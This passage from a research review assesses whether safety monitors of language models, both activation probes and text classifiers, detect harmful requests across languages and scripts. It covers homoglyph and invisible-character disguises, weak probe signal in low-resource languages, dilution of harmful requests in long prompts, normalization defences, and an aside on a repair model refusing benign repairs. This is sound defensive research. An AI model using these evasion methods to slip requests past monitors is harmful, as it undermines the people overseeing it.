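The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether mixing languages hides harmful requests from a probe. It does show that adding languages to the training data doesn't help when the probe is predicting the wrong thing. A better test would use labels for the requests themselves and compare mixed-language prompts with English-only versions of the same prompts.

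### Two studies with corrected translations

Two other studies looked at how models represent harm in languages with little training data, using translations that people had checked.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then wrote a second version of each to fit the local culture. For English, the researchers subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They calculated the same difference for each other language and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

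retained share = (r_en · r_x) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the difference in English and r_x the difference in the other language. A share of 100 percent means that harmful and safe prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative share means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average. These are the results for the corrected translations at layer 16:

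| Language | Script | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | Latin | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Latin | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | Latin | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Every share is below 10 percent except for Swahili in Llama. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references don't seem to be the main problem.

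A probe can still be useful if it retains only a small share of its English score gap. Suppose that in English the average harmful prompt scores 10 and the average safe one scores 0. If the probe retains 27.3 percent of that gap in Swahili, the gap there would be 2.73. The probe could still rank the prompts perfectly if the scores within each group varied little, but a threshold of 5 would miss nearly all of the harmful ones.

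The slightly negative shares that Oppong and colleagues found on Qwen in Swahili and Amharic are harder to reconcile with the other studies. Both Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda found that harmful prompts usually scored higher than ordinary ones in these languages. The layers were similar, and Balani and Panda also used probes trained only on English, so a difference in the prompts, particularly the safe ones, is a more likely explanation. If safe prompts in Swahili differ from those in English in subject or style, the result would change even if the model represented harm in the same way.

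Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and reviewed the machine translations by hand. To measure how well Qwen2.5-14B separated harmful from harmless prompts, Ivanova used the silhouette score. For each prompt, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other activations of the same kind and b the average distance to those of the other kind. An average near 1 means two distinct groups, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

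| Language | Script | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 0.085 |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 0.046 |

The harmfulness direction in Belarusian was also nearly parallel to the English one, while the directions in the other three languages diverged from it. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and the model may have benefited from having much more text in Russian than in Belarusian.

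These scores don't directly measure a monitor's accuracy. The silhouette score depends on the distances between groups of activations, and those distances also reflect subject and wording. A linear probe uses only one direction, so it can separate groups even when their silhouette score is low.

### Is the cause language, script or translation?

None of these five studies isolates the effect of script on a probe for harmful requests, because the language changed whenever the script did. Karne's Serbian comparisons did isolate script, but they tested SAE features for everyday subjects.

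The available evidence suggests that an unfamiliar script is not the main problem. Swahili uses Latin letters, yet it did much worse in Balani and Panda's hard test than Arabic and Hindi, which use other scripts. Hausa also uses Latin letters but retained almost none of the difference found in English. Ivanova's three added languages all use Cyrillic, but Belarusian had a much higher silhouette score than the other two.

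Refusal rates show a similar pattern. The three models Aziz and colleagues tested refused an average of 89.2 percent of harmful requests in Russian and 87.7 percent in Polish, two related languages in different scripts. Among the low-resource languages, the average was 46.4 percent for the two in Latin letters and 42.6 percent for the four in other scripts. Rates among those four varied so much, from 29.0 percent in Amharic to 50.1 percent in Khmer, that this gap means little. Aziz and colleagues also found no consistent link between a language's script and how useful its examples were for adjusting a classifier for another language.

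Script could still have an effect too small to show up in these comparisons. Tajik and Persian would make a useful pair, since they are largely mutually intelligible but Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Persian uses Arabic ones. Ivanova didn't test Persian, though, and a difference could also come from the much smaller amount of Tajik text online. Serbian would allow a stricter test because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the same harmful and harmless prompts could be tested in each script with the same probe and threshold.

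Poor translation doesn't seem to fully explain the weak signals in other languages. Oppong and colleagues found weak signals even after native speakers had corrected the prompts, and Ivanova found weak separation in Tajik and Bashkir after a manual review. But neither compared corrected translations with uncorrected ones, so it's unknown how much translation errors contribute. They probably matter most for prompts like those in XSTest, where a single mistranslated word can change whether a request is harmful.

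The amount of training data in a language fits the results best but is hard to separate from other causes. Languages with little text online also tend to have worse machine translation, and their words often split into more tokens. A language's share of web pages is only a rough guide to what a particular model has learned. In Llama, for example, Swahili retained 27.3 percent of the English difference and Hausa retained none, although both are low-resource languages written in Latin letters.

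## Does normalizing text before it is checked protect a monitor?

Replacing look-alike letters and deleting invisible characters before a check can restore a text classifier's accuracy almost completely, at least in English, but it can garble ordinary text in other scripts. Unicode's standard normalization isn't enough on its own, because it leaves Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes unchanged. Monitors that use activations have a further problem, because the activations come from the text the model received, not from a cleaned copy.

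Canonicalization reduces variant spellings to one form before a check. The first three methods below do this, and the others replace or supplement it.

| Method | What it can undo | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC normalization | Full-width and other styled letters | Look-alikes from other scripts | Loses distinctions such as 2⁵ and 25 |
| Deleting invisible characters | Characters hidden inside words | Every visible change | Misspells some words in Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala |
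| Folding confusables | Look-alikes that its table lists | Look-alikes missing from the table | Garbles text in other scripts |
| Flagging mixed scripts | Nothing, since it only detects | Disguises written in a single script | Flags ordinary mixed text |
| Repair by a language model | Many look-alikes, listed or not | Words it guesses wrongly | Slow, and can change the meaning |
| Reading the text as an image | Look-alikes and invisible characters | Changes that alter the word's shape | Needs a different kind of model |

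None of these methods reliably turns romanized text back into its original script.

### Folding and normalization in English

NFKC normalization did not help the detector of AI-written text that Creanga and Dinu tested, which still missed 41 percent of the texts with homoglyphs. The detector missed only 2 percent after a lookup table replaced common look-alikes with Latin letters.

They tested only one detector, while Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. Shill and Nandi's cleaning program deleted invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and then applied NFKC. They set each detector's threshold on unaltered human writing and kept it for the altered and cleaned texts.

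When the only alteration was invisible characters, cleaning restored 97 percent of the documents exactly. When the alteration was homoglyphs, the detectors caught 86 to 104 percent as many AI-written documents after cleaning as they had in the unaltered text. Cleaning also reduced the share of human-written documents with invisible characters that one detector flagged as AI, from 98.5 percent to 1.0 percent.

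Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters, removed more look-alikes than the short table did. But it also changed 15 percent of the unaltered documents, compared with 3 percent for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors flag more human writing. The full list maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital I can be converted to a lowercase l. The short table lacked one of the two look-alikes for capital I in the test, so it exactly restored only 31 percent of the documents with homoglyphs. The detectors evidently tolerated a few wrong letters.

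Which texts a developer cleans also matters. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on a collection that included altered texts. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught 85.78 percent of AI-written texts with homoglyphs and 73.80 percent of those with invisible characters. Cleaning each text just before the check raised both figures to 96.98 percent, the same as for unaltered text. On two collections without altered characters, cleaning made almost no difference.

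Cleaning the training data was a mistake because it turned the altered examples into duplicates of the originals. A detector trained on the cleaned data caught only 11.05 percent of uncleaned texts with homoglyphs and 1.12 percent of those with invisible characters. If even one route into the system bypassed the cleaning step, the detector would miss most of the altered texts that came through it.

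These studies concern the detection of AI writing, where small changes in letters and word choice matter a great deal. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) instead tested a safety classifier for Polish. Homoglyphs changed 5.5 percent of the classifier's predictions, and replacing Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, known as folding, reduced this to zero. Extra spaces between letters changed 10.0 percent, and a repair step reduced this to 2.4 percent. Górski and colleagues call their test "a partly closed loop" because their program reversed changes they had made themselves. Shill and Nandi's short table likewise covered nearly all the characters in their benchmark. These tests show that folding works when the table includes the substituted characters, but they do not measure how often it will include them in practice.

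### The translit benchmark

The developers of translit, a software library for cleaning and romanizing text, published a larger comparison. According to translit's *Adversarial-Text Defense*, their own benchmark covered eight cleaning tools, seven forms of normalization and six kinds of alteration. Standard normalization did nothing against homoglyphs. The main measure was exact match recovery:

XMR = (number of texts t for which P(C(t)) = P(t)) / (number of texts)

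Normalization tools that convert letters by sound scored about 0.49 on homoglyphs. They turn the Cyrillic letter р into r, which it sounds like, instead of p, which it looks like. translit's folding converts letters by appearance and recovered every tested pair, for a score of 1.000.

There were only 36 such pairs, 17 between Latin and Cyrillic and 19 between Latin and Greek. The developers acknowledge that the result doesn't show that folding would recover other look-alikes. They compared the library's Unicode data with more than 8,000 homoglyphs that Deng and colleagues had found using machine learning. The Unicode data lacked about 89 percent of that collection's look-alikes for letters.

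The measure also ignores damage to the original text, because it compares the altered text with the original after cleaning both. A program that deleted every text would score 1.000 too. A useful benchmark must therefore also report how much harmless text a tool changes, as Shill and Nandi did.

### Repair by a language model

A normalization table restores only the characters it lists, but a reader can work out an unfamiliar symbol from the rest of the word. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) tested whether language models can do the same with offensive tweets.

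The researchers took 1,000 real tweets that contained homoglyphs and wrote out the normal spelling of each altered word, which gave them 2,433 altered spellings of 982 words. They put these spellings into an existing collection of 31,962 tweets and dropped the tweets that contained none of the words, which left 29,846. The unaltered versions served as the correct answers. They used 1,100 tweets to develop the prompts and the other 28,746 to measure the quality of the repairs.

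GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B each repaired the tweets in two ways. In direct repair, the model received the altered tweet and decided which characters to replace. In indirect repair, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a marker such as an underscore, and the model then filled in the blanks. Cooper and colleagues then tested four hate speech detectors on a separate set of 700 real tweets, which people had also repaired by hand.

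The table gives the cosine similarity between each version and the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the four detectors' average F1 score without further training.

| Repair method | Similarity, 28,746 constructed tweets | Similarity, 700 real tweets | Average F1, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
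| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| cyrtranslit | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Individual detectors scored 0.57 to 0.71 on the tweets repaired by hand and 0.24 to 0.52 on the altered tweets. GPT-4o-mini's direct repairs, the best tested, raised the scores to between 0.56 and 0.69, recovering nearly all of the loss. Normalizing with NFC or NFKD brought the text no closer to the original.

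Direct repair worked better than indirect repair for both models, probably because a homoglyph's shape is a useful clue, and indirect repair removes it by replacing the homoglyph with a blank. In 172 of the altered spellings, about 7 percent of the total, every letter was a homoglyph, so indirect repair left only blanks. A check for words that mix scripts could also miss these spellings if all the letters came from one script.

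Cooper and colleagues conclude that language models are better than existing tools at repairing text that contains homoglyphs. But two of the four tools they tried were normalization forms, and the other two, Unidecode and cyrtranslit, convert letters by sound. They didn't test a table that replaces each character with the one it looks like, which might have done well, since most of the homoglyphs were Cyrillic. Their study shows that a language model can repair such text, but not that it does so better than a good lookalike table.

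A repair model can also remove the evidence a monitor needs. Both models sometimes replaced letters in swear words with asterisks without being told to. Llama also refused to repair some tweets, usually when the examples in its prompt contained offensive language. With the worst set of examples, it refused to repair 95.1 percent of the tweets.

Phishing emails provide a more direct comparison with a table. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, collected sentences from emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud. In 26,591 of them, the senders had disguised some of the words. The researchers also altered ordinary sentences from the same emails, which gave a mixed set of 325,580. They measured the share of words that each method restored correctly:

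| Method | Real cases | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55.2% | 35.5% |
| Image recognition, one character at a time | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 52.0% |
| Character model trained on this data | 99.8% | 95.7% |

translit's developers cite the 35 percent figure as the result for real phishing, but it comes from the mixed set, most of which is artificial. On the real cases the table did better, though it still got almost half of the words wrong. The trained model's excellent scores come from test sentences drawn at random from the same collection. Blackmail emails tend to repeat the same phrases, so the model would probably do worse on an unfamiliar kind of message.

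GPT-4o mini's score is partly an artifact of the measure, which compares words by position, so one missing word can make all the later ones count as wrong. But some of the model's errors were serious. It changed a sender's promise to "delete everything i've got about you" into "let you know about what you", so a monitor that checked only the repaired text would have missed the promise.

### Reading the text as an image

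Homoglyphs look the same to a reader, so a model that works from a picture of the text should be hard to confuse with them. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021) describes an early translation system of this kind. The system's translations hardly got worse when look-alikes replaced every character that had one, while a comparable system with ordinary tokens failed almost completely.

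More recent image-based models can also write text, but they are less robust. In *MIXAR* (2026), image-based models kept 54 to 83 percent of their normal accuracy on English tasks at a substitution ratio of 0.1, compared with 26 to 56 percent for token-based models. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) presents another image-based model, which draws each token as a small picture. The paper's robustness test assumed that an altered sentence would still split into the same tokens. This is usually false, so the result may be too favorable.

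To draw the text, developers must also choose a font and size, split long texts across several images, and handle right-to-left text and control characters correctly, as *When Vision Fails* (2023) points out. Image-based models can also make mistakes, and only the surrounding words can help them tell the Russian сор from the English "cop".

A developer could use an image-based classifier as a separate monitor alongside an existing chat model, but it would not change the chat model's activations or make a probe on them more reliable.

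### Damage to other languages

Almost every Cyrillic letter inside an English word is out of place, but Russian is written in Cyrillic, so folding look-alike letters into Latin corrupts ordinary Russian words. translit's documentation gives the example of Москва ("Moscow"), which its folding program turns into the meaningless mixture *mocĸвa*. The developers also found that folding toward Latin reduced the performance of a classifier for Cyrillic text almost to chance.

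Normalization can convert look-alike letters to the main script of the text, so that a stray Latin letter in a Russian sentence becomes Cyrillic. This works if the message has a clear main script. If a short message is half English and half Russian, the program would have to choose a script for each word.

Deleting invisible characters is safer, but not harmless. Besides the Persian and Sinhala cases described earlier, the Unicode Consortium cites the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which is misspelled without its invisible character. The Consortium's rules for identifiers list the contexts in which such characters have a function, such as between certain letters of a cursive script. A cleaning program could apply these rules to other text, keeping the characters in those contexts and deleting them inside English words, where they have no use.

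### How coverage differs by script

Nobody has compared monitors that check cleaned text across many scripts. The closest evidence comes from *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of how much of a text watermark survives cleaning in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. This kind of watermark is a hidden signal made by replacing characters with look-alikes or inserting invisible ones, so that software can later identify the text.

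If a character has k interchangeable forms, the choice among them can carry log₂ k bits. A language's capacity is the average of this value over the characters in ordinary text. Retained capacity is the share that remains after cleaning has made some forms identical. It doesn't measure how much text a program repairs correctly or how well a detector works afterwards.

Suppose a Latin letter has eight forms: the letter itself, six styled versions and one Cyrillic look-alike. Choosing among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. NFKC merges the styled versions with the original, which leaves two forms, or 1 bit. The retained capacity is therefore 33 percent, although the Cyrillic letter is untouched. A program that removes only the Cyrillic letter leaves seven forms, so the retained capacity is (log₂ 7)/3, or 94 percent, although the program worked as intended.

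The first table below gives averages over all the languages and includes invisible characters.

| Cleaning step | Capacity retained |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| Removing characters that mix scripts | 93% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Folding with Unicode's table | 68% |
| Deleting invisible characters, with NFC | 51% |

Folding, NFKC and the removal of invisible and unusual space characters together erased the signal in all 40 varieties. The known variants of each character had therefore become identical, though the cleaned text may not have been readable. NFKC alone removed 96 percent of the pairs that differ only in style but left 93 percent of the pairs from different scripts.

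The next table covers only visible substitutions. Brahmic scripts are a family that includes Devanagari and Bengali.

| Scripts | Retained after NFKC | Retained after removing mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 55–61% | 94–98% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Arabic | 36–53% | 94–98% |
| Brahmic and Southeast Asian | 77–91% | about 65% |

NFKC removes the fewest look-alikes in the Brahmic and Southeast Asian scripts because Unicode has few styled versions of their letters. Checks for mixed scripts remove more there because the look-alikes mostly belong to related scripts. A developer who tested a cleaning program only in English could therefore misjudge which step removes the most in Hindi or Khmer.

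Visible substitutions carry 4.78 bits per character in English but only about 0.57 in Khmer, so the high percentages don't mean that Khmer is easier to disguise. Even after NFKC, at least 2.6 bits remain in English and at most 0.5 in Khmer. But Nemecek and colleagues warn that Unicode's list of confusables is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. The measured capacity in these scripts may be low partly because some look-alikes are unlisted, and a folding program would miss those too.

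### Romanized text has no simple inverse

Folding is possible because each look-alike in the table maps to one letter. Romanization is much harder to reverse. People spell the same Russian or Hindi word in several ways, and different words can share a spelling. Even Serbian, whose two scripts correspond exactly, becomes ambiguous when people leave out accents, as they often do when typing. *Kuca* might then mean *kuća* ("house") or *kuca* ("knocks").

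A program also has to recognize which words are romanized. "Brat" is an English word for a badly behaved child, but it is also the usual romanization of the Russian word for "brother". Only the context shows which one the writer meant.

Converting everything to Latin letters instead would give both versions of a Russian message roughly the same form. translit offers this for search indexes, where an approximate match is useful. But its developers warn that romanizing Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic text loses information. They advise against doing it to a prompt because a multilingual model usually handles the original script better.

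Many people write Hindi in the Latin alphabet every day, so romanized text is often not a disguise. A monitor must be able to process it as a normal form of the language, which requires suitable training data and tests rather than a cleaning step.

### Cleaning in front of an activation monitor

A text classifier can check a cleaned copy while the chat model receives the original. A probe uses numbers that the model computes from its input, so checking cleaned text with a probe requires the developer to change that input, run the model a second time, or combine the two versions in some way. The tests above all measured text classifiers, language models or the quality of repairs, not probes, so the comparison that follows is mostly reasoning from how the systems work.

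| Arrangement | Text the model answers | Text the monitor checks | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the input | Cleaned | Cleaned | Almost none |
| Second pass | Original | Cleaned | Up to one more pass over the prompt |
| Check both | Original | Original and cleaned | Up to one more pass over the prompt |

#### Changing the model's input

Normalizing the input before the model reads it takes little compute, and the probe then reads the same activations that produce the answer. Normalization also strips the disguise from a harmful request, which helps the model's own safety training work. But every normalization error affects the user, because the model answers the altered text. A Russian speaker who asks about Москва, for example, gets an answer to a question about *mocĸвa*.

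Cleaning can even hide an attack from the model. Suppose a user pastes in a link containing a Cyrillic а and asks whether it is really Apple's website. Folding turns the link into the genuine address, so the model may say that it is safe. Translit's developers advise using a folded copy only for comparison and never to rewrite a prompt. Deleting invisible characters from English words is easier to justify, though it would also prevent a user from asking about them.

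#### Running a second pass

In a second pass, the model processes a cleaned copy of the message only to produce activations for the monitor, and the user still gets an answer to the original. The extra computation depends on the length of the prompt. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply has 500, the model normally processes 1,500. A second pass adds about 1,000, or two thirds more. If the probe uses a layer halfway through the model, the second pass can stop there, which reduces the extra computation to about one third of the normal amount. Measuring after added tokens, as described earlier, takes much less computation.

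The system can skip the second pass when cleaning changes nothing. Shill and Nandi's short table, together with their other cleaning steps, changed 3 percent of ordinary English documents. At that rate, full second passes would add an average of 30 tokens per conversation, or 2 percent. With the full Unicode list, which changed 15 percent of documents, second passes would add 10 percent. But folding toward Latin would change nearly every Russian message, so Russian speakers would experience most of the delay.

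A more basic problem is that activations from the normalized copy don't show how the model processed the original. If the model understands the original but not a badly normalized copy, the monitor could miss a harmful request. If it understands only the copy, the monitor could raise an alarm about a request the model could not have carried out. That alarm may still be useful, since the sender probably had bad intent.

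The second pass is even less suitable for a monitor meant to detect signs of deception or other behavior in the model itself, because that monitor has to read the activations that produced the reply. Activations from a cleaned copy of the prompt show only how the model processes a similar request.

#### Checking both versions

The monitor can also score both the original and the normalized text and raise an alarm if either score is too high. It then misses a harmful message only if both checks miss it. If each check flags 1 percent of harmless messages, together they flag between 1 and 2 percent. In English the increase should be small, because most normalized copies are identical to the originals and get the same score. In Russian, the normalized copies could be mostly nonsense with unpredictable scores. Developers would need to set the combined check's threshold using harmless messages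 in each language.

A monitor can also use the difference between the original text and the cleaned version as evidence. *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of AI-written text that receives the original text and several measures of how much cleaning changed it, such as the number of edits. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught 82.6 percent of AI-written texts, compared with 48.8 percent for a detector that had only trained on altered examples. Those figures are for paraphrasing and other sentence-level rewriting, so they don't show how much the method helps with homoglyphs.

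A detector that uses the difference must also learn from harmless texts that cleaning changes. Otherwise, it may treat every change as a sign of an attack and flag Russian messages simply for being in Cyrillic.

Most systems should probably always check the original text and check a normalized copy only when there is a warning sign, such as an invisible character inside an English word or a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters. This limits the extra computation and avoids normalizing ordinary Russian. It doesn't help with disguises written entirely in one script or with romanized text, so the probe has to handle those.

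## Which changes in training and design make monitors more reliable across scripts?

In published tests, monitors missed fewer harmful texts when developers trained them in many languages, carefully chose which model layer to monitor, or combined evidence from many tokens. But most of these tests didn't hold the false-alarm rate constant. They also usually changed the language along with the script, so they are better evidence about unfamiliar languages than about unfamiliar scripts.

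### Choosing a layer that languages share

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for the layer of Llama-3.3-70B at which a sentence and its translation have the most similar activations. They measured this with a universality score, or U-Score. If eᵢ is the activation for an English sentence and lᵢ the activation for its translation, then

U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j

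The second average matters because a layer can make all sentences look alike. If translations have a similarity of 0.95 and unrelated sentences 0.90, U is only 0.05. A layer with similarities of 0.80 and 0.50 has a U of 0.30 and is the better choice.

They calculated the score for 53 natural languages and 20 artificial ones, which encode English by a fixed rule such as shifting every letter along the alphabet. For natural languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. They averaged each prompt's activations at that layer over all its tokens, and trained a small neural network, OMNIGuard, to classify the result. They trained it on 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, and on translations of these into 36 other languages. They used the remaining 36 languages only for testing.

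The table compares OMNIGuard's accuracy with that of two text classifiers:

| Monitor | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Artificial languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, defensive version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

OMNIGuard appears much better than PolyGuard on unfamiliar text, but many of the benchmarks seem to contain only harmful prompts. Another classifier in the comparison scored almost 0 percent on five of the seven benchmarks the researchers translated and about 50 percent on the other two. A monitor that flagged nothing would get these scores if the five contained only harmful prompts and the other two were half harmless. In that case, a monitor that flagged everything would score 100 percent on the five.

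OMNIGuard averaged 88.4 percent on those five benchmarks, and PolyGuard averaged 61.5 percent. On the two mixed benchmarks, PolyGuard scored slightly higher, at 77.4 percent to OMNIGuard's 75.9 percent. Some of OMNIGuard's advantage may therefore come from flagging more text of every kind. The same could be true of AegisGuard's surprisingly good result on artificial languages. Comparing the monitors at the same false positive rate would settle this.

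The evidence for the choice of layer is stronger because the benchmarks also contain harmless text. The classifier averaged 73.4 percent at layer 57, compared with 68.3 percent at layer 75, 64.4 percent at layer 10 and 59.1 percent at the last layer. This fits the earlier finding that scripts differ most near a model's output.

Some of OMNIGuard's complexity may be unnecessary. Aziz and colleagues trained it on the same high-resource languages as their own simpler classifier, then gave both a few examples from each low-resource language. The simpler classifier did as well or better, especially in Qwen.

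Verma, Hines and colleagues didn't test any language in two scripts. Serbian, which is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, was one of the languages held out of training, so they could have added the same prompts in its other script with little effort.

### Text classifiers trained in many languages

A text classifier has to learn each language in its own training or get it from the model it is built on. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three quarters were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations with chatbots.

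The translations seem to have preserved whether a text was harmful. Three people judged each item in a sample of 50 per language, and their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions almost always matched. However, the judges often disagreed about what counted as harmful, even in English.

Kumar and colleagues also tested text that mixes languages. On one benchmark, the main PolyGuard model's F1 score was 94.1 in English and 88.6 in mixed text. On another, it was 87.9 in English, 83.0 in translation and 85.1 in mixed text. Mixing languages therefore lowered the score by a few points, and on the second benchmark full translation lowered it more. These results are more informative than the near-chance scores Li and colleagues got from probes, because the labels in Kumar and colleagues' benchmarks described the prompts themselves.

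The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers that support 119 languages and dialects, although 13 languages account for 94 percent of the training data. In most of the others, the classifiers rely largely on what the underlying Qwen3 models had already learned. To reduce the classifiers' reliance on single words, the developers paired unsafe questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a cake".

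Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict setting counts controversial texts as unsafe, and its loose setting counts them as safe. The table gives F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of prompts labeled for toxicity. The Qwen3Guard figures are for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Language | Script | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | Points lost |
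|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 89.0 | 88.9 | 77.4 | 11.5 |
| Italian | Latin | 89.3 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 13.3 |
| English | Latin | 91.2 | 92.1 | 74.8 | 17.3 |
| Indonesian | Latin | 74.6 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 20.4 |
| French | Latin | 89.4 | 90.8 | 68.9 | 21.9 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 91.3 | 91.9 | 68.0 | 23.9 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 89.1 | 90.6 | 62.4 | 28.2 |
| Korean | Korean | 86.9 | 86.2 | 54.9 | 31.3 |
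| Japanese | Japanese | 90.2 | 91.3 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 84.9 | 88.4 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| 30 others (average) | Various | 78.6 | 83.9 | 43.9 | 40.0 |

On the strict setting, Russian and Japanese did about as well as English. But on the loose setting, every named language in a non-Latin script lost more than every named language in Latin script. The same was true of the 4-billion-parameter model. A shortage of examples can't explain the loss in Chinese, which has the largest share of the training data.

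Still, this is weak evidence of an effect of script. Russian lost only 2 points more than French, and the languages differ in more than script. On a benchmark of model replies, the choice of setting hardly mattered in any language, and strict scores ranged only from 76.6 to 78.4. The safer conclusion is that changing a threshold can affect some languages far more than others.

The best setting also depends on how a benchmark defines harm. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) later reported that the same Qwen3Guard model scored higher on the loose setting in all ten named languages, with an overall average of 87.1 instead of 78.9.

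Scores that are similar across languages can still be poor. Llama Guard 3 scored between 46 and 51 on RTP-LX in every named language. Russian and Arabic were no worse than the rest, although neither is among the eight languages *PL-Guard* (2025) lists for Llama Guard. A developer therefore needs both the score in each language and the gaps between them.

### Pairing a text with its transliteration

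The U-Score finds a layer where a model already represents translations similarly. Training can try to produce similar representations across scripts as well. Contrastive training, for example, uses many pairs of a text and its transliteration, and rewards the model when the two texts in a pair have more similar activations than unrelated texts do.

Let aᵢ be the activation for a text and bᵢ the activation for its transliteration. A common form of the loss is

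Lᵢ = −log [exp(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ)]

where the sum covers every transliteration in the batch and τ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. Suppose the batch has two texts and τ is 0.1. If a text has a similarity of 0.6 to its own transliteration and 0.5 to the other one, the loss is 0.31. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.3, it falls to 0.007.

Because this changes the model's activations, developers would have to retrain existing probes, as they do after other model updates. The training should probably act on middle layers, so that the model can still write in the right script. The pairs should include spellings that people actually use, such as *jiska matlab*, as well as the software's *jisakaa matalab*.

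A cheaper option is to leave the model alone and train the probe on pairs. The developer adds a penalty to the probe's usual loss:

penalty = λ (s(x) − s(x′))²

Here x and x′ are the same text in two scripts, s is the probe's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first section's example, changing the script moved an activation from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.6), and a probe with weights (2, −1) lost the signal. With weights (1.5, 2) and no bias, both versions score 1.95. The penalty favors weights like these, but it would also be zero for a probe that gave every text the same score, so the weights are useful only if harmless texts score lower.

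Aziz and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Bu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, that train models to form consistent representations across languages. Such training might also make representations more consistent across scripts, but comparing languages alone would not show whether it did.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public version of Gemini. The probes use activations from halfway through the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

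The main problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a short harmful request can be hidden in a large amount of ordinary code. If the request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the other 900,000 tokens each score −1, the average is −0.999, and a probe that averages all the tokens would miss the request.

A probe can instead use only the highest-scoring token. The MultiMax probe does this for several learned patterns and adds the results. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by chance. If each token in a harmless 900,000-token prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, about 59 percent of such prompts would trigger at least one.

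Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculates a weighted average within each window and uses the highest average. A single odd token then has less influence, and distant harmless text can't dilute the signal.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
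| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The researchers trained all four probes without long prompts. A separate attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3 percent of the attacks in them, but training it cost 22 times as much. A better design therefore provided much of the benefit of extra training data.

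The same may not hold for scripts. Combining many tokens helps when some of them carry a normal signal, as when a message has a few misspelled words or switches briefly to another language. If the whole message is in a script that weakens the signal everywhere, no window will contain a strong one. OMNIGuard has the opposite weakness: it uses a layer that represents different languages similarly, but it averages all the tokens. A monitor could combine OMNIGuard's choice of layer with the window design, though neither group tested this.

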